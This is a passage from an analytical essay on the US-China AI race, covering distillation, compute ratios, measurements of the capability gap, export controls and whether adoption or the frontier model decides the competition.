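China could also discover more algorithms of its own. It has four times America's population and twice as many new doctorates in science and engineering, although America attracts researchers from all over the world. The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousand times as much top-level research labour speeds up progress only 25-fold. With the labour weight of 0.47 calculated earlier from that estimate, four times the researchers would raise research effort 1.9-fold, while twice the experiment compute would raise it only 1.4-fold. A fourfold talent advantage could therefore outweigh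 the American leader's advantage in experiments, though not in training. The group itself argues from its estimate that even a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would barely matter. Its point about leaks is more convincing, and human talent will matter less as AI does more of the research.

Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, which means training a model on answers generated by a more capable one. This gives the new model some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without its developer having to repeat that training. American officials have accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder.

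Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a follower can nearly match a leading model with far less compute. They indicate that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Over that time, efficiency growth of 6-fold a year would reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 2.3. Part of the remaining difference could be due to distillation, good Chinese research, or an error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

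American companies have recently made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. This comes from an anonymous source, and companies also miss release dates for ordinary reasons. Z.AI is still making progress. It released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month and says a new design lets the model match others three to four times its size.

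If Chinese progress depends on American models, the present lag is a poor guide to what would happen if America slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish abilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If the leader pauses while five times ahead, a follower that keeps growing 20-fold a year catches up in 6.4 months, but one that can manage only 5-fold a year without American models to learn from takes a year.

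### What the tests measure

Epoch AI estimates how far Chinese models lag American ones by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding how long ago the best American model had the same score on Epoch AI's index. It counts scores within one point as equal. By this measure, the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. It was never shorter than four months, and every model at the frontier during this period was American.

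For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with America. The average gap was four months. However, this method counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap was six months. Another way to estimate it is to start from the average difference in scores, which was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap was

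8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Even this estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. American companies also don't always release their best models. If China were only four months behind, it should have had a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) thought it probably didn't, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

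Government tests show similar or slightly longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested only hacking ability, found the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

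Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July seemed to end the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

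Kimi K3 was much weaker on hacking tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, with 41 real flaws in browser software, the best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder sees this unevenness as support for the distillation allegations. It is consistent with distillation, because a student model can't easily copy skills that the teacher model's safeguards keep it from showing, but Moonshot may simply have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

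News reports often give the gap as a percentage.

- Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent.
- ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, down from 9 per cent in May.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, gave about 3 per cent in October.

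Gaps in test scores don't translate into months of lead, and they can make a large difference look small. If one model scores 97 per cent on a test and another scores 94, the gap is 3 percentage points, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes.

Chinese models can look further behind on harder tests. In late October, the testing company Artificial Analysis added more difficult software and science tasks to its index, along with more private questions. The Chinese article *Why are American models ahead again?* (Qi, 2026) reports that in December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. A Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index, so much of the drop came from the new tests. Qi considers the new tests a better measure because they show whether a model can do long and complicated work. The results are also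 consistent with Epoch AI's warning that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months. The stricter measurements from the first half of the year gave six to eight months, so a gap of six to nine months at the end of 2026 seems more likely than one of four.

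*AI 2027* predicted a six-month gap for mid-2026, which was close to the measured gap even though China hadn't pooled its chips. Without pooling, the AI Futures Project's 2025 figures put OpenAI's compute at 5 to 10 times DeepSeek's, which translates into a lead of 6.4 to 9.2 months at 20-fold annual growth. That range matches the measurements well, but several errors could be cancelling out. For example, Chinese developers may have had worse algorithms than the formula assumes and made up for it through distillation.

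### Why the date can reverse the result

The AI Futures Project's confidence in an American lead depends on when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The group expected this to happen in 2027 or 2028, when Chinese chipmakers would still be far behind. It agrees that China will be in a strong position if this doesn't happen until the 2030s, because China could have its own advanced chips by then and can expand its electricity supply more easily than the United States.

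When China gets those chips depends partly on export controls. With mediocre enforcement, the group expected China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, and America's lead to be slight in 2027 and almost gone by 2030. With strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment, China's chip independence could be delayed until the late 2030s, and America could keep a strong lead until 2035 or later.

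A calculation with invented compute ratios shows how the two factors interact. It uses 20-fold growth in effective compute for 2027 and 4.3-fold for 2033, assuming that both chips and algorithms will be improving more slowly by then.

| Decisive year and enforcement | American leader's compute relative to China's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, weak | 2 times | America leads by 2.8 months |
| 2027, strict | 4 times | America leads by 5.5 months |
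| 2033, weak | 0.8 times | China leads by 1.8 months |
| 2033, strict | 4 times | America leads by 11.4 months |

In this example, enforcement adds less than three months to the lead in 2027 but more than a year in 2033. By then, weak controls have had longer to change the compute ratio, and slower growth means that any given ratio translates into a longer lead. A forecaster who expects the decisive period to come late should therefore care more about export controls than one who expects it next year.

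Since the group made this argument, its forecasts have moved in America's favour. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Chinese chipmaking also looks unlikely to remove the American lead by 2030, since Huawei, using Chinese memory, will probably make around 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

The US has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced computing power in foreign data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes this rule and the measures against distillation as a threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

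If the rule cut off every rented chip, China would lose between 24 and 38 per cent of its compute, based on estimates for the end of 2026. Under the formula, a one-time loss of that size would set China back only one to two months. But a developer that rents most of its chips could lose far more. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign compute. In the earlier slowdown formula, with β at 1 and λ at 0.5, a company that loses about 60 per cent of its chips progresses half as fast.

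A company that progresses at half the leader's pace falls another six months behind every year. If Chinese developers can't replace the chips, the rule could therefore matter much more than the one-time calculation suggests. They might still get chips through licences, smuggling or Huawei, and the rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

The AI Futures Project thinks better enforcement would be cheap. The agency responsible had a budget of about $200 million, and one think tank recommended $57 million for improvements. But the group says it would prefer an agreement between the two countries to stop racing, because it worries more about AI that people can't control than about which country builds it.

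### Whether the first frontier model decides the competition

Another view is that the country that makes the most use of AI across its economy will win. Qi recalls that when Chinese developers had almost caught up, some people in the industry thought that powerful models were becoming a commodity and that applications would decide the competition. Companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so using a model that is seven months older may make little difference to them.

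Suppose country A's AI is worth 20 per cent more than country B's to each company that uses it, but only 30 per cent of companies in A use it, while 50 per cent of companies in B use theirs. If B's AI is worth 1 unit to each company that uses it, every 100 companies gain a total of 36 units in A and 50 in B.

China has some advantages in this kind of competition. Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less to use than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a test of users' preferences, according to Axios. Because the model is open-weight, companies and governments can adapt it and run it on their own computers. China also leads in robots, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, although robots succeed at only 12 per cent of some real-world tasks. In 2025, CAISI judged DeepSeek's models worse than American ones in performance, cost and security, but found that DeepSeek was contributing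 to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, tracks whether developers outside China start to choose Chinese open models by default.

Compute also matters for widespread use, because models need it to produce every answer. Chinese developers partly avoid this problem by releasing open-weight models, which foreign users run on their own chips. But those users don't necessarily pay the developer. Z.AI's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026). OpenAI expected to spend almost 500 times that on compute in 2026, so popularity has not yet given Chinese developers the money to match American spending.

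The disagreement is largely about what happens after AI automates AI research. If progress then levels off or experiments become a bottleneck, the country that is behind will reach similar abilities some months later, and the country that uses them more widely will benefit more. But if the first country to automate research keeps extending its lead, as in the earlier example where a 5-fold difference becomes 22-fold in six months, wide use of older models may not make up for the gap. The evidence from Anthropic partly supports the second possibility, but it comes from one company and can't show how long the acceleration will last.
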